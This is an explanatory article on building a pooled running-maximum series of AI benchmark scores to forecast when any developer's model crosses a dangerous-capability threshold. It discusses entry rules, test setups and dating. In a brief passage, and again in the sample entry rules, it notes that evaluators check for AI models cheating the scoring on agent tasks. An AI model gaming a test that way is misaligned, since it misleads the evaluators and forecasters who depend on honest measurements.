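# Building a running-maximum capability series from the benchmark scores of many AI developers

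## What a running maximum across developers is, and the data behind it

A running-maximum capability series records, for each date, the highest score that any AI model released by that date has reached on some measure of ability. Forecasters use such series to estimate when a model will cross a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a new kind of harm becomes practical, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without expert help. They build the series from test scores, which AI developers, independent evaluators and public websites publish in large numbers and under differing conditions.

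People who have to prepare for a threshold face the same deadline whichever company's model crosses it first. A series built from one company's models shows only when that company will cross it, and that date can't be earlier than the first crossing by any company. According to scores that the research organisation Epoch AI published in September 2026, OpenAI first passed 156 points on Epoch's capability index on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic first passed that score on 28 May, with Claude Opus 4.8, and Google DeepMind on 13 August, with Gemini 3.7 Flash. A forecaster who followed only Google DeepMind would have dated the first crossing about six months late.

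Following only the current leader does not solve the problem, because the lead changes. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*. The leader also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

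### Definitions and a toy example

Give each eligible model *i* a release date rᵢ and a score sᵢ. The running maximum at date *t* is then

M(t) = max { sᵢ : rᵢ ≤ t },

the largest score among eligible models released by date *t*. "Eligible" means that the model satisfies the entry rule, which the forecaster fixes in advance and which settles the models, settings and dates that may enter. M(t) can stay flat or rise, and it never falls. A record is a model that scored higher than every earlier eligible model when it came out; many charts label such models "state of the art on release", or SOTA.

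The pooled series takes the maximum over the models of all developers, while a single-developer series, M_d(t), takes it over the models of developer *d* only. At every date the pooled series equals the highest of the single-developer series. The first date on which the pooled series reaches a threshold *c*, T(c), is therefore the earliest of the dates T_d(c) on which each developer's series first reaches it. This is the formal reason to pool when the question is about "any" model.

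Suppose three developers, A, B and C, release five models in one year.

| Release | Model | Score | A's series | B's series | C's series | Pooled M(t) | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A1 | 50 | 50 | – | – | 50 | yes |
| March | B1 | 47 | 50 | 47 | – | 50 | no |
| May | C1 | 55 | 50 | 47 | 55 | 55 | yes |
| August | A2 | 54 | 54 | 47 | 55 | 55 | no |
| November | B2 | 61 | 54 | 61 | 55 | 61 | yes |

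The pooled series crosses a threshold of 52 in May, A's own series in August and B's in November. A2 is A's best model so far, but it does not raise the pooled series. The mean of the three developers' best scores also lags, reaching 52 only in August, three months after C1 came out.

Leaving a model out can only lower the series or leave it unchanged, so an incomplete pool can make crossing dates too late. An inflated score can make them too early, and it keeps the series too high until another model reaches that score. In the toy example, if C1's true level were 51 and a lucky test run produced the 55, the pooled series would be too high from May until November, and the true crossing of 52 would be A2's in August. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that luck has helped, so the upward bias is systematic and needs a correction.

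When two models released on the same day both outscore every earlier model, Epoch AI counts only the stronger one as a record. This excludes five models in its data (o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), each of which OpenAI released on the same day as a stronger model. The convention doesn't change M(t), but it does change the number of records, which matters when someone fits a line through them.

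### Benchmarks, leaderboards and hubs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has real faults in public software that a model must repair. The score is usually a percentage and applies to a model in a particular test setup (the prompt, tools, surrounding agent software and computing budget). The same model may well score differently in another setup.

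A leaderboard ranks entries on one benchmark or in one voting system. A benchmark hub gathers scores on many benchmarks, from its own tests and from outside sources. Epoch AI runs such a hub, and its data files give the origin of each outside score, so users can keep or drop whole classes of source.

A running maximum over a single benchmark may work well for a year or two, but it flattens as the best models approach full marks, even if the models keep improving. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A series covering several years therefore needs either a succession of benchmarks or a scale that links them.

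### Who decides what gets tested

A model can set a record only if somebody tests it. Who makes that choice differs from one kind of source to the next.

Scores are easiest to compare when one evaluator runs every model in the same way. For its own runs, Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature (the setting that controls randomness), gives no system prompt, and repeats most tests, typically 16 times on GPQA Diamond. It chooses which models to test, giving priority to leading releases from the main laboratories. It also looks for the best models with downloadable weights, models from outside the United States, and models whose training compute it has estimated. It cannot test models that a company uses only internally, so those have no score. Another drawback of treating every model the same way is that a GPQA Diamond answer in the wrong format gets no credit. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%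 on that test, where guessing earns 25%. Such failures probably matter less for models near the top.

METR, an organisation that evaluates how far AI models can act on their own, is also a single evaluator, but it uses a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that the model completes with 50% success. For GPT-5 it is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs on each task, after a trial phase in which staff choose agent software that suits the model. The setup varies somewhat between models to try to bring out what each can do. METR decides which models to test, tends to prioritise evaluations relevant to risks from autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. As of its May 2026 update, the list lacked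 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, although GPT-5.5 had outscored every earlier release in the Epoch AI data. METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and those are the ones a running maximum would pick out. METR was still reporting difficulty with measurement in November, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

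Using scores from outside sources extends a hub's coverage but gives it less control. The hub chooses which benchmarks to copy, but each benchmark's creators choose which models appear on it. Epoch AI favours outside benchmarks that capture economically valuable work, have rigorous evaluation, are widely used, and would cost too much to run in-house. It takes results from official leaderboards where it can and relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify them, so the reliability of a record on one of these benchmarks depends on the maintainer's checks.

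Developers publish scores in the technical reports and model cards that accompany a release. They choose which benchmarks to show, which settings to use, and which rival models to include. These scores are available on release day, which helps keep a series current, but they can be higher than independent measurements. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings, but ten points would be enough to create a false record on many benchmarks. Stanford HAI reports other cases in which models scored lower in independent tests than their developers had reported.

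On an open-submission leaderboard, the teams that choose to enter decide which models get scored. Outside teams submit results to the public SWE-bench leaderboard, usually for systems that combine a model with the team's own agent software. A popular model may therefore have many entries and a less popular one none, and the top entry reflects the team's engineering as well as the model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists SWE-bench Verified among the tests that Epoch AI runs itself, so the benchmark's name does not show whether a score comes from the leaderboard or from Epoch AI. A forecaster who takes the higher of the two scores for each model unknowingly mixes two test setups.

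Arena visitors compare answers from two models and choose the better one, and the site turns their votes into chess-style ratings. Visitors supply the questions, while the site and the developers decide which versions of a model answer them. According to Stanford HAI's report, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 in March 2026, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. With four companies within 22 points, small shifts in the votes can change who holds the record. The report also cites a 2025 argument by Singh and colleagues that if developers can test or swap variants outside the public record, the published rating is a selected one. Critics said Meta had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its rankings, which Meta disputed. Because voting scores measure what people prefer to read, they are the weakest of these sources for a threshold about dangerous skill.

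### The Epoch AI table of September 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general capability on a single scale. Epoch AI estimates it from the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks, giving more credit for success on harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

ECI uses all the kinds of source above except human voting. Of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's list of 21 September 2026, 13 are its own runs, 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 come from developers' reports. The last group consists mostly of older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, which Epoch AI added to widen the range of difficulty, so selective reporting by developers can distort the newest scores only to a limited extent. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, and relies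 on its own runs and the independent leaderboards, which publish unfavourable results too, to offset this. It excludes Arena-style ratings because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. METR's time horizons are among the 32 outside sources, so agreement between ECI and METR is not fully independent confirmation.

Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product and links to public code.

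The September table uses data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. Each row gives a model's name, developer, release date and ECI score, the lower and upper ends of a 90% interval, and a label that marks records. The table covers models released since the start of 2023 and keeps separate lists of records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and non-reasoning models. From September 2024 onwards, every record in the pooled series is a reasoning model. The non-reasoning list ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its score of 137.63 was a record only within its own group, because OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.67 two months earlier.

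| Release date | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | 6.64 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 6.03 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 1.96 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 2.43 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 0.45 |
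| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | none (fixed point) | 2.49 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 0.29 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 2.77 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 2.01 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 1.15 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 2.33 |
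| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 3.16 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 0.77 |

OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Until Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's own series would have served almost as well as the pooled one. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the record for 16 days and Gemini 3 Pro for 23 before OpenAI took it back. No OpenAI model in the table matches Claude Fable 5's score, including July's GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who decided in 2024 to track only OpenAI would have lost little accuracy for 21 months, but could not have known in advance when that would change.

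The intervals around the scores are wide compared with the gaps between successive records. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, but each model's interval is about 6 points wide and the two nearly coincide. GPT-5 Pro leads GPT-5 by only 0.29 points. The order of neighbouring records is therefore uncertain in several places, but noise of this size is far too small to explain the rise of almost 26 points from the first row to the last.

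The pooled series is flat at 162.48 from 9 June to the end of the data. Newer records exist, but appending them to the table is not safe, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together and new data can move the score of a model that nobody has retested. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.06 in the September table and 162 in Lee's comparison. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in Lee's comparison and 169 in the account by Bogaart and colleagues. The set of benchmarks also grew, from 41 in June to 59 in September. In November, Bogaart and colleagues announced a change of statistical method that moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now defines the intervals as Bayesian credible intervals, but the September table predates this definition. Because each download is a separate vintage of the data, it is safest to rebuild the whole series from one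 download.

A model can also set an ECI record without having a dangerous capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and both fell short of the standard for an employee. A more worrying problem for a forecaster is that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its field but get a low ECI score, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Such a model would never appear as a record. For a hacking threshold, Epoch AI's separate index of cybersecurity benchmarks is the more natural input, and the definition of M(t) stays the same.

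### The order of the work

With the sources in hand, the work goes in this order:

1. Write the entry rule, before looking at which models it lets in. A rule chosen afterwards can manufacture or remove a record.
2. Put the eligible models on one scale. They took different tests, and a maximum over unlike scores means nothing.
3. Estimate how far the highest scores overstate the models behind them, and correct the running series accordingly.
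4. Fit a trend to the corrected records and test how well it predicts records that it has not used.
5. Set the pooled series beside each developer's own and measure the lags, meaning the time between one series reaching a score and another reaching it.

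## Deciding which models, settings and dates count

Two forecasters who start from the same benchmark scores can end up with different records because they choose different models, settings and dates to count. Most of these choices depend on the question the forecaster wants to answer. Someone who wants to know when outsiders could first misuse a model of a given strength needs models that outsiders can use, in settings they can choose, dated from when those settings became available to them. Someone worried about what an unreleased model might do inside the company that built it needs a different list. The first question is easier to answer because nearly all published scores are for models that outsiders can use.

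### Availability

A model may be open to everyone, open to selected customers, announced but not yet released, or used only by its developer. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, defines the frontier as the publicly available model with the highest ECI score at the time of testing. That is a sensible default, but "publicly available" needs a precise definition. People can download some models, reach others through a programming interface (an API), and use a few only in a web app, where running a long test is awkward. An older Epoch AI table lists Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a web-app model from August 2025, without an ECI score, and the September 2026 table omits it.

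Ready-made availability labels need checking too. In the data behind an Epoch AI analysis of whether progress has accelerated, the access label for both o3-pro and GPT-5.2 is "Unknown". A filter that kept only models with a confirmed API would drop both, even though o3-pro held the record for two months.

Limited releases are the hardest case. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI recounted that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* METR added an early version to its time-horizon chart on 8 May, but the September ECI table has no row for the model. The last record in that table is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June and placed in the same class in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Counting limited releases would therefore make this class of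 model enter the series about two months earlier, but the effect in ECI points is unknown.

June is the right date for a forecast about ordinary users, but April is better for one about theft or about misuse by someone at a partner organisation. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public version may be less capable at a dangerous skill than its general score suggests. A second series that includes limited releases covers theft and partner misuse, and gives some early warning of changes in the public series.

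Using announcement dates shifts the series further. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Dating o3 by its announcement puts its score of 147.06 three days after o1's 142.67, so Gemini 2.5 Pro never holds the record. But the score belongs to the version OpenAI released in April, so the December date would credit an unreleased model with a later version's results.

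Internal models have a stronger claim to inclusion in principle, because a model can do harm without ever going on sale, but their scores become public only when a company chooses to publish them. Three of the 17 record points in Epoch AI's acceleration analysis are models that their developers never released: Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, all from December 2021 or January 2022. Including them raises the record at the end of January 2022 from 104.57, InstructGPT's score, to 109.97. The difference disappears in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 reaches 118.62, so the choice affects only the first few months of the series. Those months still help to set the slope of any line fitted through the early points.

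### Variants of one model

Developers sell the same generation of model in several sizes and strengths. Small versions rarely affect a running maximum, but high-compute versions often do. In the September table, the high-compute versions are OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer and account for five of the thirteen records. Leaving them out lowers the running maximum only in the periods below. The last column converts the gap into time at 14 points a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for the best reasoning models.

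| Period | With Pro models | Without Pro models | Gap in points | Gap in days of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Jun – 6 Aug 2025 | 147.51 (o3-pro) | 147.06 (o3) | 0.45 | 12 |
| 7 Oct – 17 Nov 2025 | 150.29 (GPT-5 Pro) | 150.00 (GPT-5) | 0.29 | 8 |
| 11 Dec 2025 – 4 Feb 2026 | 155.07 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 153.31 (GPT-5.2) | 1.76 | 46 |
| 5 Mar – 22 Apr 2026 | 158.55 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 156.49 (GPT-5.4) | 2.06 | 54 |
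| 23 Apr – 8 Jun 2026 | 161.71 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 158.67 (GPT-5.5) | 3.04 | 79 |

By 23 April 2026, including Pro models raises the series by the equivalent of about two and a half months of progress. The difference in when the series passes a given score can be smaller, because a new record may arrive sooner. The series passes 160 on 23 April with Pro models, and 47 days later without them, when Claude Fable 5 appears on 9 June. Excluding Pro models also makes the last step look larger. Fable 5 scores only 0.77 points above GPT-5.5 Pro but 3.81 above GPT-5.5, and a reader might mistake the larger gain for a leap by Anthropic.

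Versions that use extra computing belong in the main series because anyone willing to pay could use them, and the outsider's question is about what people could use. However, their scores reflect both a better model and more spending on computing, and other developers' models in the same table may not have had the same advantage. A second run should therefore exclude these versions to show how much the series depends on them. It should list the excluded models individually, because a search for "Pro" in the name would also remove Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, where the word marks a product tier, and with them both of Google DeepMind's records.

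Each updated version of a model should count as a separate model with its own date. Averaging the versions' scores, or carrying the best score back to the first release, would describe a model that nobody could use at the time. For example, Google DeepMind released at least three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which scored 144.63, 143.04 and 145.84 points in the September table. The May version scored lower than the March one.

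### Reasoning effort

Many recent models let the user choose how long the model works on a problem before answering. ECI gives each model one value, based on its best score on each benchmark across all settings. A model's value may therefore combine a high-effort score on one test with a medium-effort score on another. Picking the best of several noisy scores also adds some upward bias.

ECI-H, an independent rebuild of the index that adds human baselines, treats every effort level as a separate test-taker, so Claude Fable 5 has four entries. The highest of those entries is the score of a setting that a user could select. But splitting a model's results over four estimates leaves less data for each, and the average test-taker in ECI-H has about six scores.

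The older Epoch AI table, which also listed effort levels separately, shows how much the choice of setting can affect a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 137.97 without extended reasoning and 142.39 with up to 32,000 tokens of it (a token is a short piece of text). That 4.4-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and its Pro version. For o3, medium and high effort differed by only 0.1 points. The top setting does not always score highest, as GPT-5 scored 150.00 at medium effort and 148.45 at high effort. This reversal may be due to differences in which benchmarks were run at each setting.

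Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a stronger example of the same point. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize foundation, which created it, scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard setup, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2%, twice its result at low effort. The maximum setting also cost less to run than any of the others, at $26,098 compared with $49,791 for no reasoning.

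For a single benchmark, a workable rule is to take the highest effort level on public sale, whatever it scores. This sometimes lowers the recorded score by a point or two, but it stops the forecaster from choosing a setting after seeing the scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also compares the leading models at their top effort settings. But a top-effort series ignores cost. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra on that index at about 15% of the cost per task. The series doesn't show that change, though it matters a great deal to a malicious user with a small budget. If the threat depends on cheap, repeated use, the rule should set a spending limit per task instead.

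### Test setup

The same Astra model that scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup scored 99.9% on another one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, on tasks that it does not publish. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2, released earlier that month, scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 therefore keeps the record if the series counts only standard-setup scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra takes it if the series counts each model's best score on any setup.

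The gap is so wide because the standard setup deletes the model's earlier reasoning and observations. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the low scores of OpenAI's models to two features of the test software. After every move in a game, the software deleted the model's private reasoning. The model still had a list of past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages, including early observations, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the games with the reasoning kept and old material summarised instead of deleted, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

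OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion. But ARC Prize later ran Astra on held-out tasks and found an even larger gap in percentage points, so that interest doesn't fully explain the effect.

Small handicaps can also add up, so a test with no glaring fault can still produce a score that is far too low. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine features of a test, such as reasoning, tools and agent software. If each feature, set a little too low, preserves 95% of what the model could do, and the losses are independent, the test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of the model's ability. At 90% each, it captures 39%. These figures are only a rough illustration because, as they note, real losses interact and can partly cancel out.

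A forecaster also can't correct scores from a weak setup by adding a constant, because the penalty depends on the effort level and very probably on the model. Across all effort levels, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup.

ARC Prize publishes both results, clearly labelled, because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models through one minimal interface that favours no provider. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends tests that match how its products actually run. Its position is fairly strong for a threshold forecast, because a criminal with a subscription gets the product, not the minimal interface. The standard setup is better for following a trend across developers, especially now that adapter scores have reached the ceiling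 and can't show further progress. It seems best to keep two series and quote a crossing date from each. It would be a mistake to take the higher score for each model and treat the result as one series.

Results from outside teams widen the range further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software that writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. The paper reports 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. At about the same time, the best result ARC Prize had verified on its held-out games was 7.78%. A series that accepted both kinds of score would have risen by about 90 points in July 2026, even though no better model had been released.

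There are good reasons to keep the 98.98% out of a model series. Zeng and colleagues measured it themselves, on games that anyone can study in advance. They ran Opus 4.8 first, then ran Fable 5 on every game where Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game, so the total belongs to neither model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports state-of-the-art scores only on its semi-private and private tasks, to reduce the risk of overfitting and leaked answers. With the same setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The 98.98% is still useful evidence of what determined users can get out of models already on sale, so a forecaster would do well to record it separately.

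Entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard combine different models with different agent software. The forecaster can either require one common agent for all models or treat each combination as a single entry and not credit the record to any one model's developer. Published figures rarely make it possible to separate the effects of the model and the agent software afterwards. Gringras and Salahshoor report that 53% of a SWE-bench Verified score remains with weaker agent software, but they note that the comparison behind that figure also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

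METR fits the agent software to each model, choosing from options that range from its own programs to developers' products such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most of the older models ran on one common agent, which METR modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview. Both models set time-horizon records, so the modifications apply to points that a running maximum uses. METR also checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish, to avoid understating its capability, and reviews runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring, to avoid overstating it.

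Systems built for one contest need a separate rule. Faisal reports that an entrant called Fields Model won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts such purpose-built entries in a separate category from general models, and a general-capability series should also keep them separate. A series that tracks a threshold for a specific dangerous task may need to include them, because a specialised program that could do the task would still be dangerous.

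### Release dates

The date given for a model can vary between tables from the same organisation. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025 in the older table, to 31 March in the September 2026 table, and to 9 April in the data for the acceleration analysis. OpenAI's o3 overtook it on 16 April. Google DeepMind therefore held the record for 22, 16 or 7 days, depending on the file, and would not have held it at all if the last date had been a week later. The 15-day difference hardly affects the trend, since it amounts to about 0.6 points at 14 points a year. It has more effect on counts of how long each developer led, or how many days one developer trailed another.

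Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "date". The older table lists a release date for each version and a publication date, which usually belongs to the whole model family. For example, the 5 June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a publication date of 25 March 2025, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a publication date of 20 June 2024. A forecaster who sorts by publication date therefore dates some scores before the release of the versions that achieved them.

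A published series seems to contain an error of this kind. The acceleration analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.32 and a date of 24 May 2024, which makes it one of the 17 record points. But the older table lists the May version at 126.16 and the September version at 132.22, so the analysis appears to have combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. With the September date, the model is not a record, because o1-mini, released twelve days earlier, scored 136.43. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.00 in June, becomes a record point instead. The published maximum is therefore between 2 and 4 points too high from late May to mid-September 2024. That period begins about six weeks after the date the analysis gives for its change of trend.

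Simple checks catch some of these errors. The September table dates "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" to 25 January 2024, which contradicts the model's name. This doesn't change the running maximum there, because the model's score of 125.98 is just below the record GPT-4 set in March 2023. Claude Instant has no date in the acceleration data, so it can't be included in a running maximum.

The best date for a score is the day the public could first use the tested version, and the best source for that date is the developer's release notice. The test date is unsuitable because it also depends on the evaluator's workload. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its chart 77 days after the model's release, so dating the score by its publication would place the model's capability 77 days too late in the series.

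### Starting point and minimum number of scores

The first model in a running maximum is a record by default, however weak it is. The earliest models in the September table are Meta's LLaMA models of 24 February 2023, the best of which scored 109.71. If that score counts as the opening record, GPT-4 appears to beat the record by 16.5 points 18 days later. That leap is an artifact of where the table starts, because the acceleration data, which go back further, show that GPT-3.5 had already reached 118.62 in March 2022. Epoch AI avoids the problem by starting its trend for non-reasoning models with GPT-4, which it judges to be the first truly frontier model in the dataset.

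Loading models from before the chosen start date also works, provided they have enough scores. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023 because too few benchmark results exist for them. It relaxed this rule for the acceleration analysis but found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it went back no further than December 2021. The start date strongly affects the slope of any single straight line. In that analysis, growth was 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, and a line through the whole period would blend the two rates. A forecaster should fix the start date for a stated reason, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, before seeing which date gives the most striking slope.

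Requiring a minimum number of scores keeps models that few people have tested from distorting the maximum. Epoch AI requires results on at least four of the index's benchmarks. In the acceleration analysis, it accepted three for models from before 2023, although every model at the frontier had at least four. Refitting the index with the extra models changed the rankings very little. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd.

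Estimates can be imprecise even for models above the minimum. Qwen3-Max scores 143.82 in the September table, but its 90% interval runs up to 157.77, almost 8 points above the record at the time of its release. If its central estimate had been near the top of that range, the series would have been far too high for months. A forecaster could also set a maximum interval width, but that tends to penalise models from less familiar developers, which are tested less.

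A stricter minimum also means new models enter the series later. When Epoch AI compared downloadable models with closed ones, it had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2. It warned that this made the gap between the two groups look larger than it was. GPT-5 Pro also had no ECI score in that table, but it appears as a record in the later one. Scores for the last few months of any series may rise as more results come in, so the forecaster should mark those months as provisional and not treat a flat stretch there as a slowdown.

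### Who gets tested

When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, Willison noted in a weblog post that Claude Fable 5, Astra's most obvious rival, had no published result. The score was therefore a record only among models with published results.

Academic papers do little to fill such gaps, because most of their scores could not set a record and many lack the details that an entry rule needs. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the models tested in the median paper were 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time. The difference was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used models with an ECI score. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the test date. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

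Critics of METR's model selection argue that METR mainly adds models it expects to advance the frontier, and that developers are training hard on the kinds of task METR uses. They say these two practices together make a smooth upward trend almost inevitable. Defenders reply that a straight line also depends on when stronger models arrive, which METR does not control.

METR attributes the gaps mainly to limited capacity. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, because staff have to set up access, choose agent software, restart failed runs and check for cheating. METR puts risk-related evaluations first, but it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It says it publishes every estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. If METR keeps to this policy, it won't withhold an estimate because the result is disappointing, which answers the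 most serious version of the charge. One of the time-horizon work's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stands by the core results but agrees that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

The acceleration analysis includes a copy of METR's data up to November 2025, which only partly supports the criticism. Of the 33 models in it, 15 set a record on release and 18 did not. Some of the 18 fell far short of the record, so METR evidently doesn't test only models that are likely to set one. Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 54 minutes when GPT-5 already had 137, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 39 minutes, compared with 91 for o3.

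The charge matters less for a running maximum than for a fit that uses every tested model. The choice of weaker models affects the slope of such a fit, but only untested models above the record can distort a running maximum. Here METR's problem is closer to the reverse of the one its critics describe, as the missing estimate for GPT-5.5 shows. A delayed estimate has the same effect until it is published. METR took 15 days to publish its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 36 for GPT-5.4, and 55 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A METR-based series is therefore likely to show new records late and to be too low at its newest end.

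### A sample set of entry rules

These rules suit a forecast of when any publicly available general-purpose model will reach a given ECI score. Rules 4 to 6 add the requirements for a series based on a single benchmark. Applying the rules to the September 2026 table leaves the same thirteen models as record-holders.

1. Admit general-purpose models from every developer and country, with or without downloadable weights. Log systems built for one contest or one benchmark separately.
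2. Admit a model once any member of the public can use it, free or for payment, through an app, an API or a download. Exclude models that a company has only announced or uses only internally. Keep a second series that adds limited releases, dated from the first access by outside customers.
3. Treat every released version and every separately sold variant as its own model, including high-compute variants. Then repeat the calculation without o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and report the difference.
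4. For ECI, accept the index's practice of using the best score on each benchmark. For a single benchmark, use the highest reasoning effort on public sale, even where a lower one scored better.
5. For a single benchmark, build the main series from one evaluator's standard setup. Build a second from setups that the developer offers to all customers and that an independent evaluator has run. Do not mix the two, and quote a crossing date from each.
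6. Where held-out tasks exist, ignore scores on the public ones. Accept a score only if its source names the model version, the effort level, the setup and the tester. For agent tasks, require a check for cheating.
7. Date each model by the first day on which the public could use the tested version, according to the developer's release notice. Do not use the date of the announcement, of the model family's first release or of the test. If a conflict remains, run the series with both dates.
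8. Start the series on 12 September 2024, with the first reasoning models. Load all earlier eligible models first, so that the opening value is the real maximum and not the score of whichever model comes first.
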